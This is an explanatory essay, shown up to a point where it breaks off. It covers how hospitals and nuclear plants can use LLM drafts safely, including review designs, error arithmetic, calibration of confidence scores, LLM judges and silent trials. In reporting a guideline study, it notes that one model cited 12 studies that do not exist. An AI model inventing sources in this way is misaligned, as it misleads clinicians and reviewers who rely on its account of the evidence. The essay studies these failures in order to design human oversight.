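Some critics think people should keep writing certain documents even if reviewers caught every error in a model's draft. They argue that people learn things by writing these documents that they wouldn't learn by checking text they didn't write.

### The case against drafting licensing documents

*Fission for Algorithms* (2025) is by Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, and Heidy Khlaaf, the head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. They argue that nuclear licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. To get a licence, a company has to work out what could go wrong, compare ways of preventing it and explain why the resulting plant is safe. The documents it submits record that reasoning.

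Suppose an engineer is writing about what happens if a new plant's auxiliary feedwater pump fails. To explain how the second pump would take over, she traces its power supply and finds that both pumps depend on the same switchboard. If an LLM writes the section from the design documents, every sentence may be correct, yet nobody may notice that the pumps share a switchboard.

Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that review can make up for this. They expect reviewers to trust convincing text too readily, and think checking a draft closely enough to prevent this would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but it tested tools from early 2025 on a different kind of work. The safety analysts who worked with Sinha Roy estimated that an LLM's draft would save about half the effort. Neither figure measures how long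 a careful review of a safety chapter takes.

Some of the accuracy figures are out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2024 OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50% on short factual questions. Those models are now several generations old, and answering such questions is very different from drafting a chapter from design documents. Newer results are better but still mixed. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found that leading models answered questions about plant documents with up to 100% accuracy, but they took about eight minutes per question, and slight changes to the prompt led to wrong answers. The laboratory also tested several less advanced models on 450 questions from an application to raise a reactor's power, and none scored above 60%.

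The argument about understanding would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. But the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, which calls on the US government to ban generative AI from permitting, relies mainly on error rates. Error rates change with each new model, so they are a weak basis for a permanent ban. The ban would also cover uses that don't replace anyone's reasoning, such as software that looks for contradictions in a chapter an engineer wrote herself.

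### The reply from developers and the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". According to Nuclear News, the department's nuclear office intends to have AI write drafts while experts spend their time refining and reviewing them.

This reply works fairly well for Gordian, which only converted a safety analysis that people had already done. Experts had also written detailed instructions for each step, specifying what every section required and requiring the tool to cite its sources. An engineer probably learns little about a reactor by converting a finished analysis into another format, so the company loses little by having a model do it. The objection is much stronger if the model writes the analysis itself.

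The expert who reviewed Gordian's chapter found it consistent with a "Revision 0", meaning a first version. But the department said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. A safety limit is a value the plant must not exceed, while an operating range is the set of values within which operators normally keep the plant. An engineer who had calculated the limit would be unlikely to confuse the two, but a reviewer could easily miss the mistake because both numbers are real and may appear in the source.

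Developers also argue that faster drafting can make plants safer. Jackson Harter of INL told Cowboy State Daily that faster drafting leaves his team more time to develop and test safety measures. This is plausible only if managers don't shorten the schedule by the time saved. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, told Axios that AI should help nuclear workers do more and never replace them.

These are statements of intent, and the department's plans go well beyond drafting. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a talk at a symposium in Vienna by Rian Bahran, a senior official in the department's nuclear office. Bahran said that AI would help design reactors "with humans in the loop", but one of his slides put human intervention in a plant's normal operations at less than 5%. Khlaaf called this part of a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop. The slide was about running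 future plants, so it doesn't contradict the promise that experts will validate licensing documents, but it is a good reason to write that promise into a rule.

### Evidence that could decide between them

INL has proposed a demanding test of AI-drafted safety documents. Sinha Roy and colleagues would have a model write a safety analysis for a test facility that already has an approved one written by people. Experts who didn't work on the approved version would compare the two. The model would then write the analysis again in another format, and Department of Energy staff would conduct a mock review using the criteria for real submissions. Sinha Roy and colleagues have published a one-chapter case study, which doesn't include the mock review.

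Even the full test would show only whether the document is good enough. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection is about the engineers, so someone would have to test them as well. Two randomly chosen groups of engineers could get the same design data and the same number of hours. One group would write the analysis and the other would correct an LLM's draft. A month later, both groups would explain, without the document, what happens when a particular pump fails. They would also have to find everything that a design change affects.

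The department's reply would be convincing if the engineers who corrected the draft did as well as those who wrote the analysis. If they did clearly worse, the objection would hold even if both groups' documents were equally good. Nobody seems to have published such a test for nuclear licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 review in which NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman looked for studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work and found none.

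### Writing a note as part of clinical reasoning

Nolan and Burke make a similar argument about clinical notes. To write a note, a doctor has to pull together what the patient said and what the tests found, list the problems, consider possible diagnoses and decide on a plan. They warn that doctors who leave this to a model may get worse at reasoning, and that nobody would then be able to challenge the model's output. They suggest that the doctor write the note and the LLM review it.

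Their own study measured transcription errors, so it can't show whether doctors reason less well when a model writes their notes. They cite a study of endoscopists who may have lost skill after using AI during colonoscopies, but finding abnormalities in a bowel is very different from writing. Clinicians in the Wisconsin scribe trial did say their work took less mental effort, which is good if they spent less effort on remembering and typing, but bad if they spent less on thinking about the diagnosis.

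The argument applies to some parts of a note more than others. A doctor learns little by typing that the patient's cough began on Tuesday, but writing why the cough is probably asthma and not heart failure may make her realise she never asked about swollen ankles. A hospital could therefore let a scribe draft the history and have the doctor write the assessment and plan.

A regulator's written decisions have a similar purpose. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that having to justify a decision in writing makes reviewers engage with the evidence and leaves a record that others can challenge. He warns that copying the AI's reasoning into the record keeps the form of review but weakens its function. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, so this concern isn't limited to the industry's critics.

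### Four groups and the tests for them

Few hospital or plant documents involve as much reasoning as a safety analysis. An organisation can sort the outputs it wants from an LLM into four groups:

1. A person does the work. An LLM may search for documents beforehand or look for mistakes afterwards, but it doesn't write the first version.
2. Independent verification. An LLM may write the draft and one person corrects it. A second qualified person then checks the result from the source, without relying on the first person's work.
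3. One reviewer. A person compares the draft with the source and approves it before it takes effect.
4. Release with later audit. The output takes effect immediately, and someone checks a sample afterwards.

Five tests help choose the group. The most important is severity, which depends on the worst plausible error, not the typical one. Most mistakes in a discharge summary are harmless, but leaving out the plan to restart a blood thinner could lead to a stroke.

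The organisation should also ask whether someone would notice an error before it did harm. If software sends a condition report to the wrong department, that department will usually notice and pass it on. But if the restart plan is missing, the family doctor has no reason to suspect an error.

Whether staff can undo the error matters too, and this partly depends on how soon they notice it. For example, they can correct a wrong label in seconds but can't undo a stroke caused by an error.

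Another test is whether the reviewer has the source at hand, which a family doctor reading a discharge summary often doesn't. An explanation from the model doesn't replace the source. Stein describes an experiment with clinicians in 13 American states, in which an accurate AI model raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when the model also explained its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

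The last test is whether the tool only reads, drafts, or also acts. NIVA's search for past events, for example, only reads, and the engineer decides what to do with the results. An AI scribe drafts a note that has no effect until the doctor signs it. Software that reroutes a report or sends a letter acts, so a reviewer loses the chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect.

A tool that takes actions is safer if it can take only a few. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming, told Cowboy State Daily about a planned LLM that will pass data between computer models of nuclear fuel. Her team will limit it to established procedures and software that the researchers already trust.

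An organisation can apply the tests in this order:

1. If the people responsible need to do the work to understand the problem, a person does it.
2. If the worst plausible error is minor, release the output and audit it later.
3. If the reviewer can't consult the source in the time available, provide the source or have a person do the work.
4. If an error could kill someone, injure them permanently or disable safety equipment, and it would probably stay hidden or staff couldn't undo it, require independent verification.
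5. Give everything else one reviewer.

A tool should act on its own only when its outputs qualify for release with later audit. Otherwise, it can prepare the action and wait for approval. Laws may require more review than the tests do. For example, American nuclear plants must have a second person verify their designs, even if an error would be easy to spot.

### Eight outputs sorted

The table applies these tests to four outputs from a hospital and four from a nuclear plant.

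| Output | Worst plausible error | Would it show in time, and could staff undo it? | Is the source at hand? | What the tool does | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and plan for a patient with unexplained weight loss | The doctor misses a cancer | Often not | Only partly, because much depends on the doctor's judgement | Drafts | A person does the work |
| Drug changes in the ulcer patient's discharge summary | She doesn't restart her blood thinner and has a stroke | No | Yes, in the ward notes and drug chart | Drafts | Independent verification |
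| History from a routine follow-up visit | The note gives the wrong start date for a symptom | Usually | Yes, the doctor was in the room | Drafts | One reviewer |
| Subject tags on letters that a doctor has already read | Staff take longer to find a letter | Yes | Yes, in the letter | Acts | Release with later audit |
| Analysis of how a new reactor could fail | The design keeps a hazard that nobody noticed | Often not | No, because there is no complete list of hazards | Drafts | A person does the work |
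| List of valves to shut before work on the feedwater pump | Steam or hot water kills a technician | No | Yes, in the drawings and at the pump | Drafts | Independent verification |
| Answer about similar leaks at other plants | The engineer starts with the wrong cause | Usually, when the engineer inspects the pump | Yes, in the cited records | Reads | One reviewer |
| Department assigned to a report about a broken office chair | The repair starts a few days late | Yes | Yes, in the report | Acts | Release with later audit |

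It's often better to sort the parts of a document separately than to sort the document as a whole. A hospital can't have two doctors check every line of every discharge summary, but the pharmacist who checks the drug list could independently verify the drug changes. For the ulcer patient, the pharmacist would need to open the day-three note as well as the drug chart, because the chart may show only that the ward stopped the blood thinner. One doctor could review the rest of the summary.

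The same tool can also belong in different groups depending on how people use it. An answer about leaks at other plants needs only one reviewer if the engineer also inspects the pump. If she plans to keep the pump running based on the answer alone, a second engineer should check the records independently, because a mistake could leave the plant without a working standby pump.

An LLM can still help when a person does the work, by checking it. Nolan and Burke, for example, suggest that it should review the doctor's note. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, says the company uses AI to check its plans and designs. If people finish their own work first, a poor check leaves them with at least what they would have had without AI. But they may work less carefully if they expect the software to find their mistakes. Stein warns that reviewers can also treat the lack of a warning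 as evidence that there is no problem.

Software has to classify the report about the broken office chair before anyone has read it, so the decision is harder than it looks in the table. Using the audit group is safe only if the software can reliably tell a report about a chair from one about a feedwater pump.

### Release by confidence threshold

Suppose a plant's screening software gives each condition report a confidence score for being minor. The plant chooses a threshold. The software releases reports that score at or above the threshold without anyone reading them first, and people read the rest.

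The table shows invented results for 10,000 condition reports, of which 1,000 are relevant to safety. Reading one report takes 15 minutes, so reading all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours.

| Threshold for release as minor | Reports released unread | Reports that people read | Reading time | Safety-relevant reports released as minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 hours | 8 |
| 95% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 hours | 60 |
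| 90% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 750 hours | 130 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 500 hours | 280 |

With a lower threshold, the plant saves more reading time but misses more safety-relevant reports, and each further reduction saves less time per additional report missed. At a threshold of 99%, the plant saves 1,000 hours and misses eight safety-relevant reports, or 125 hours saved for each one missed. At 95%, it saves another 500 hours but misses 52 more reports, which is fewer than ten hours for each. Between 90% and 80%, it saves less than two hours for each additional report it misses.

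A plant can't judge this tradeoff from a vendor's automation rate, such as the 87% reported for Nuclearn's tools. It should compare the number of reports missed under automation with the number its own screeners miss. If the screeners miss 20 of the 1,000 safety-relevant reports when they read everything, missing eight more may be reasonable to save 1,000 hours, especially if the plant spends some of those hours on the difficult reports. Missing 280 more would be much harder to justify.

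The same threshold also applies to every safety-relevant report, however serious. One of the eight might be about a missing warning sign and another about the feedwater pump. The plant can reduce the risk of missing a serious report with a fixed rule that sends every report about safety equipment to a person, whatever its score. The rule should use the equipment number as well as the worker's description, because a worker might write only "oil on floor near pump".

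### Check the model's confidence against outcomes

All of this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 95% of the reports it scores at 95% should be minor. The scores in the invented table are consistent with this. Of the 2,000 reports scored between 95% and 99%, 52 are relevant to safety, so 97.4% are minor.

A real model could be much less reliable. Suppose 3% of the reports it scores at 99% or higher are relevant to safety. The plant would release the same 4,000 reports and save the same 1,000 hours, but it would miss 120 relevant reports instead of eight, and it couldn't detect the difference from the scores alone.

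To check calibration, the plant needs past reports that experts have classified without seeing the model's scores. It groups these reports by score and counts how many in each group the experts classified as minor. It needs a large sample from the highest group, because nobody will read new reports that score that high. If experts examine 300 reports from that group and find none relevant to safety, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 40 of the 4,000.

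The source of the score also matters. If a plant asks an LLM how confident it is, instead of using a trained classifier like MIRACLE's, the LLM may write "95%" as it writes any other text, and the number may have little to do with how often the LLM is right. The plant can still use the number if it predicts outcomes well in tests.

Idaho National Laboratory found that small changes to a prompt can produce wrong answers, so the plant could also have the model classify each report several times, with differently worded instructions, and send the report to a person whenever the answers differ. This would catch some errors caused by wording, but it would miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

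The plant has to repeat the calibration check whenever the supplier changes the model, someone rewrites the instruction, or the reports change, for example after the plant installs a new type of pump.

Confidence scores work better for labels than for long documents. A discharge summary may contain 50 statements, and a score of 98% for the whole document doesn't show the doctor which one to check. Software could score each statement separately, but a missing plan for restarting a medication would have no score because it isn't in the text. A hospital shouldn't release a discharge summary unread because it has a high score.

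## Build the review step and calculate what it leaves

Once a hospital or plant has chosen which drafts need review, it has to decide what the reviewer sees, how much time they get, what happens when they reject a draft and whether a second person checks it. Researchers have published little on how these choices affect the review of LLM drafts. Much of the useful evidence comes from older research on nurses who check each other's medications.

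### Links, first judgements and checklists

Linking every statement in a draft to its source makes checking faster. In the ulcer patient's summary, the doctor could go straight from the restart plan to the day-three note. But if the summary has 50 statements and she spends five seconds on each link, checking them all takes more than four minutes. She will probably open only a few, so the software should put the links for drugs, doses and follow-up first.

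The software should also show when a statement has no source. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) built an LLM that grades answers to patients' questions. It had to name the guidance behind each grade, or leave that field empty if none applied. A reviewer could check the grades with empty fields first, although the researchers didn't test whether this helped anyone catch errors.

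Links don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing statement has no link. Software could also list the entries in the record that the draft doesn't use. A hospital stay can produce hundreds of entries, so the hospital would have to limit the list to drug changes, abnormal results and plans for after discharge.

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the draft. The doctor might spend 30 seconds writing down which drugs the ward changed and what the family doctor needs to do, then compare her notes with the draft. Siddique cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that cognitive forcing significantly reduces over-reliance on AI. Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer.

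Siddique also estimates the benefit for engineers who search for hazards. The engineer first makes a list alone, and the AI then suggests additions. If *h* and *a* are again the shares of hazards that the engineer and the AI each find alone, the share on the final list is

h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × a

The first 0.7 means the AI keeps 70% of its ability to find something new after processing the engineer's list. The second means the engineer accepts 70% of the AI's new findings. With the same 85% for the engineer and 65% for the AI as before, the result is about 90%, compared with 68% when the engineer reviews the AI's draft.

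All of these values are assumptions, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the 68% is based on managers cutting the engineer's time by 40%, while the 90% is based on no cut. With full time in both cases, the formulas give 70% for reviewing the AI's draft and 90% for thinking first. With 40% less time in both cases, they give 68% and 67%. In this model, then, thinking first loses its advantage when the engineer's time is cut by 40%.

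It also takes much longer than 30 seconds if the reviewer doesn't know the case and has to read the notes first.

A checklist can prompt the doctor to look for what is missing. For a discharge summary, it might include which drugs the ward stopped, when each should restart, which test results are outstanding and who will follow them up. But staff often skip items. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff detected or avoided a median of six out of eight planned errors and hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half of them checked the dose, which was the most commonly performed item.

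A doctor can easily tick a box without looking at the record. If the checklist asked her to enter the restart date herself, she would have to open the record, and the software could then compare her date with the one in the draft. This takes longer, so the hospital should reserve it for the few facts that could cause serious harm if they were wrong.

### Time and the authority to reject

Reviewers also need time reserved for reviewing. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip medication checks and how hospitals can prevent it. Common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses deliberately skipped checks when they considered the risk low or felt confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy.

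Hospitals and plants can protect review time by scheduling it, away from phones and other interruptions. They should base the schedule on how long careful reviewers take, including the time they need when a draft is bad. Suppose the schedule allows three minutes per draft, and a doctor spends all three reading. She rejects one draft in ten and writes those summaries herself, taking seven and a half minutes for each, the average in the Kyoto trial. She then averages 3.75 minutes per draft, a quarter more than the schedule allows. She can keep to the schedule only by rejecting fewer drafts or reading faster.

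Permission to reject a draft is therefore of little use without time to replace it. Reviewers may also hesitate to disagree with someone senior. Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses might not question a drug that a senior nurse has prepared. A junior engineer might likewise not question a draft her manager has already praised.

One solution is to send disagreements to a third person. Collaco and colleagues did this when grading an AI assistant's answers. Two doctors graded each answer without seeing each other's grades, then discussed any disagreement, and a third doctor helped settle it if necessary. In a plant, this would mean that neither the drafter nor the drafter's manager could simply overrule the engineer who rejected the draft.

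### Independent verification and double-checking

Nuclear plants and hospitals both use a second person to check important work, but the second person may do very different things.

Suppose a worker shuts a valve so that a technician can repair the feedwater pump. In independent verification, a second worker goes to the valve later, identifies it from the work package and checks its position. The second worker doesn't ask the first which valve it was, because if the first had shut the wrong valve, the second could then check the wrong one too. Plants also use concurrent verification, in which two workers stand at the valve and agree that it is the right one before either touches it. This can prevent a mistake that nobody could undo, but they can influence each other more easily.

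The same principle applies to documents. If an LLM drafts the list of valves to shut, the second engineer should make a list from the drawings and then compare the two.

In a hospital double-check, two nurses verify the patient, the drug, the dose and other details before one of them gives the drug. If the check is independent, the second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In practice, the first nurse may instead hold up a syringe and ask, "Five millilitres, right?" Both versions can produce the same two signatures, so the record doesn't show which one took place.

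### What studies of medication checks found

Comparable figures for nuclear independent verification are hard to find, so hospital studies are a better guide to what a second check achieves, though their results are weak and mixed.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate was 29% lower with double-checking, but the researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. It amounts to one fewer error per about 1,160 medications. If each second check takes a minute, nurses spend about 19 hours to prevent one error, which may be reasonable for chemotherapy but probably not for paracetamol.

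Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm more than single-checking does. The review identified only three good-quality studies. One found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, another found no significant association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. In the observational studies, nurses double-checked from about half to almost all of the doses.

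*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still didn't notice the error. Resuscitating a child is about the worst setting for careful checking, so this result shows how badly a double-check can fail but is weak evidence of how well one works on a quiet ward.

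*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a more favourable result and attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking. Only 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions had omitted doses, so the estimate is based on few events.

*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 units in Italy. Of the 35 that limited second checks of drug preparation to high-alert drugs, 24 reported five or more errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 that checked every drug and 9 of the 24 that had no second check. The difference between checking every drug and checking none was not statistically significant. The survey is weak evidence against checking only the riskiest drugs, because the units reported their own errors and the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between them. Units with many errors may have introduced checks for dangerous drugs in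 response.

These studies don't show that a second check is useless, because many researchers never established whether the second nurse worked independently and may have measured only the effect of two signatures. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals define independent checking, focus it on higher-risk situations and provide the staff to do it. But they have little evidence on how to get nurses to comply, since only four of the 14 studies tested ways to improve compliance, such as reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record the checks.

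The results should worry anyone who relies on a second review of LLM drafts. A nurse compares a few details with a prescription that contains the right answer, while a second doctor may have to compare 50 statements with a week of notes and has many more chances to miss something.

### Language models as authors and as critics

A model can also check a document that a person has written or reviewed. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high as both authors and critics of German cancer guidelines. Better models have since become available.

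As authors, the models searched the internet in August 2025 and proposed updates to a lymphoma guideline whose new version was still confidential. Their proposals matched only 37% and 40% of the 30 substantive changes the experts made. The drafts looked plausible but contained many errors. OpenAI's model cited 12 studies that don't exist, and 16 of the 26 trial results it reported were correct. The share of correct results fell from 85% in the first half of the document to 38% in the second.

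The models, acting as critics, checked 28 guidelines that experts had updated that year. They found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, and content errors in most of them. One error in the formula for a leukaemia risk score could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk and changed the first treatment. People needed 10 to 15 minutes per guideline to verify what the models flagged, and running both models cost less than 50 cents.

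Knauer and colleagues conclude that LLMs are currently better at critiquing than at writing. Their figures can't quite prove this, because the researchers compared the models' proposals with a full list of changes but didn't search the 28 guidelines for errors the models had missed, which may be most of the errors.

A better argument for using a model as a critic is that its mistakes do less damage. A false alarm takes up a minute of an expert's time, and a missed error leaves the document as it was. If a model writes the draft and invents a study, however, someone has to notice before the draft is released.

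Which errors a model catches also depends on its instructions. While writing the lymphoma update, the models repeated an invalid trial number from a published paper. Knauer and colleagues found that the models tended to copy existing errors when they weren't explicitly told to audit. A hospital that asks a model only whether a summary matches the record will miss old errors that the summary has copied. The model needs a separate instruction to look for contradictions within the record.

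Smaller tasks may also help. OpenAI's model was 99.2% accurate when it looked up facts about 80 trials one at a time. This suggests giving a checker one statement at a time, with its source, instead of asking whether a long document is correct. To find omissions, the checker would have to take each important fact in the source and look for it in the draft.

A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. Knauer and colleagues had Gemini list suspected errors and OpenAI's model filter that list. The filter can remove false alarms but is unlikely to catch errors that Gemini missed. The researchers compared this to having two people check a document, but acknowledged that the second model might anchor on the first's answers.

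### How well a model agrees with doctors

Collaco and colleagues measured how many errors an LLM judge missed when checking an AI assistant's answers. Between March and August 2026, 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic had 1,285 exchanges with the assistant. Doctors graded each answer, and the judge then graded the same answers using the same criteria. The judge had the passages that the assistant had used and a separate collection of approved medical information.

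The judge put 93.1% of the exchanges in the same one of four categories as the doctors. On the simpler question of whether the assistant had responded correctly, the results were:

| Doctors' grade | Judge passed it | Judge flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Incorrect | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge therefore passed about 10% of the answers that doctors considered wrong. If doctors had read only the 372 flagged answers, they would have had 71% less to read, but 35 of the answers they skipped, about 4%, would have been wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those errors were.

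Half of the judge's 50 false alarms were answers it flagged as incomplete or too vague. Some of these criticisms might have been fair even though the doctors disagreed, so agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of the judge's accuracy.

Collaco and colleagues warn that one AI system may overlook another's mistakes. Their judge and assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and may have had access to some of the same information. The 10% miss rate counts only mistakes that the doctors noticed, including any that the judge accepted because it shared the assistant's weaknesses. It excludes mistakes that both the doctors and the judge missed. A hospital that uses the judge after a doctor's review should worry most about these, because the doctor has already removed the errors that people spot easily.

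A larger share of the judge's flags would also be false if the assistant made fewer mistakes. The doctors considered 28% of its answers wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the judge performed just as well, it would flag about 96 of every 1,000 answers, and just over half of those flags would be false. Reviewers might then start to dismiss the flags.

### How many errors a second person leaves

Suppose again that an LLM gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong and that the first reviewer misses 30% of these, leaving 15. This time, each wrong draft contains one serious error. A second reviewer would also miss 30% of the errors if they reviewed the original drafts alone. If the two reviews are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the remaining 15, which leaves 4.5 errors on average.

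Reviewers probably don't miss errors independently, since an error that one person missed is often hard for the next to see. Nuclear risk analysts allow for this with a standard method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It comes from Sandia National Lab's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (final version 1983), which provides methods for estimating how often people make mistakes that affect a plant's safety equipment.

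Let *k* be the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone, here 0.3. THERP has five levels of dependence, and each gives a different chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first has already missed:

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate | Errors left from 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 30% | 4.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 33.5% | 5.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 40% | 6 |
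| High | (1 + k)/2 | 65% | 9.75 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 15 |

The formulas raise the miss rate from *k* toward 1, which is certain failure. They close a twentieth of that gap at low dependence, a seventh at moderate and half at high. These fractions are assumed, not measured, so the results are best used to compare designs.

Dependence between reviewers matters most when the reviewers are good. If each reviewer alone missed 1% of errors, moderate dependence would raise the second reviewer's miss rate to about 15% for errors the first had missed. A plant that multiplied 1% by 1% would expect one error in 10,000 to get past both reviewers, but the formula gives about 15 in 10,000.

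Analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related, for example in time, place and purpose. Dependence might be high if a second doctor reads the edited draft right after the first doctor, at the same desk and with the first doctor's signature on the screen. It should be lower for a pharmacist who works from the ward notes in another room and hasn't seen the first doctor's edits.

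Even two reviewers who never meet can miss the same errors. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other 25 are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. The first reviewer still misses 30% overall, or 15 errors, but 12.5 of those are hard. The second reviewer therefore leaves 6.5 errors, slightly more than at moderate dependence. If both reviewers struggle to spot omissions, keeping them apart isn't enough, and the second may need a different method, such as starting from the record instead of the draft.

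Siddique estimates that three engineers and an AI working separately would together miss about 12% of hazards. Almost all of these belong to a set that Siddique assumes everyone overlooks, so adding a fourth engineer with the same training would barely change the result.

The medication research suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on low dependence. If a second review reduced the remaining errors by 29%, as in the classic comparison of double- and single-checking, 10.7 of the 15 would remain, slightly more than under high dependence. Giving a drug differs a lot from reviewing a summary, and we don't know how independent those checks were, but the 4.5 errors in the first row look optimistic for an ordinary second signature.

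The first reviewer may also become less careful because someone else will check the draft. At high dependence, a rise in the first reviewer's miss rate from 30% to about 46% would cancel the benefit of the second review. At moderate dependence, the rate would have to rise to 75%. Making the reviews more independent therefore also protects better against a careless first reviewer.

### Where to spend the hours

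At three minutes per draft, reviewing all 1,000 drafts takes 50 hours. Reviewing them all a second time adds 50 hours, while reviewing just the riskiest tenth again adds five.

The number of errors caught in those five hours depends on how many of the 15 remaining errors are in that tenth. The table assumes moderate dependence, so the second person catches 60% of the errors in the drafts they read. In the last two rows, an LLM checker chooses the drafts. These rows assume that it flags 5.4% of the correct drafts, as Collaco and colleagues' judge did, and that people read every flagged draft.

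| Drafts that get a second review | Extra staff time | Remaining errors in those drafts | Errors left overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 | 15 |
| All 1,000 | 50 hours | 15 | 6 |
| A random tenth | 5 hours | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| The riskiest tenth, if it contains 60% of the errors | 5 hours | 9 | 9.6 |
| Drafts flagged by an LLM that finds 90% of the errors | 3.3 hours | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Drafts flagged by an LLM that finds a third of the errors | 2.9 hours | 5 | 12 |

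With a good checker, the hospital gets nearly the same result as a second review of everything, using less than a tenth of the staff time. But the 90% figure comes from answers that no person had corrected first, while a doctor has already missed these 15 errors. If many of them are omissions, the lower figure may be more realistic, since Fox and colleagues found that LLMs often struggled to tell when someone had removed a fact from a note.

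As with condition reports, a fixed rule can reduce this risk. The hospital could require a second review of every draft summary that includes a change to a blood thinner, insulin or an opioid. These drafts are likely to contain many of the most dangerous errors, though they may not contain most of the errors overall.

A hospital should also compare a second review with giving the first reviewer more time. Spending another 50 hours on the first review would double it to six minutes per draft. If that reduced the miss rate from 30% to 12%, six errors would remain, the same number as after a moderately dependent second review. Nobody can say in advance which would work better, but the hospital could test both on drafts with planted errors.

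Three minutes is probably too little to review a discharge summary. Doctors in the Kyoto trial took about six and a half minutes to edit each draft. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 drafts once takes 108 hours, while writing all 1,000 from scratch takes 125. If the second reviewer needs as long as the first, reviewing them twice takes 217 hours, so the hospital would have to justify the extra time by better summaries.

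## Check the review in operation and know when to stop

A model and its reviewers can do well in tests and much worse a year later, because suppliers change models and reviewers get used to them, and a hospital may not notice the decline. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge the overall error rate. The software wasn't an LLM, but a doctor who signs an LLM's discharge summaries one at a time can't judge its overall error rate either.

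### From a silent trial to routine use

The safest way to start is a silent trial, which *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines as connecting an AI system to the hospital's working systems without letting it affect patients' care. Doctors would write discharge summaries as usual while the LLM wrote its own version of each, which nobody on the ward would see. Assessors would then compare the two versions.

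*AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something closely tied to the outcome that matters. Few patients will have a stroke during a two-month trial, but the hospital can count the summaries that omit a plan to restart a blood thinner. As the IAEA points out, the trial can also expose weaknesses in the staff's own work. The hospital should keep these results, because once doctors start from the model's drafts, it can no longer easily measure how well they write on their own.

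A silent trial can't measure the catch rate, because nobody reviews the drafts. The hospital has to measure that after release, preferably on one ward first. A hospital or plant could divide the process into four stages:

| Stage | What to measure | Who may halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Errors in the model's drafts and in the staff's own documents | The project leader |
| Release to one ward or department | Catch rate, remaining errors, review time and delay | The senior person on duty |
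| Release to more units, a few at a time | The same measures, separately for each unit | The senior person on duty in each unit, or the head of safety for all of them |
| Routine use | Audits, planted errors, incident reports and how well staff work without the tool | The same people |

The senior person on duty needs to be able to switch the tool off at any hour without calling the supplier. The head of safety shouldn't also be responsible for meeting the savings target.

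The first ward is often one that volunteered, so its results may be better than the next ward's. A short silent trial on each new ward could reveal local problems, such as the use of "MS" to mean magnesium sulphate.

There is little agreement on how to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) covered 75 articles selected from 891. It found no formal guidelines, and researchers used very different terms and methods. According to the eye-care magazine mivision, a project called CANAIRI is writing guidelines, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

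### Signs that review has become a formality

Once the tool is in use, the software's logs can suggest that reviewers have stopped checking. Each sign also has an innocent explanation:

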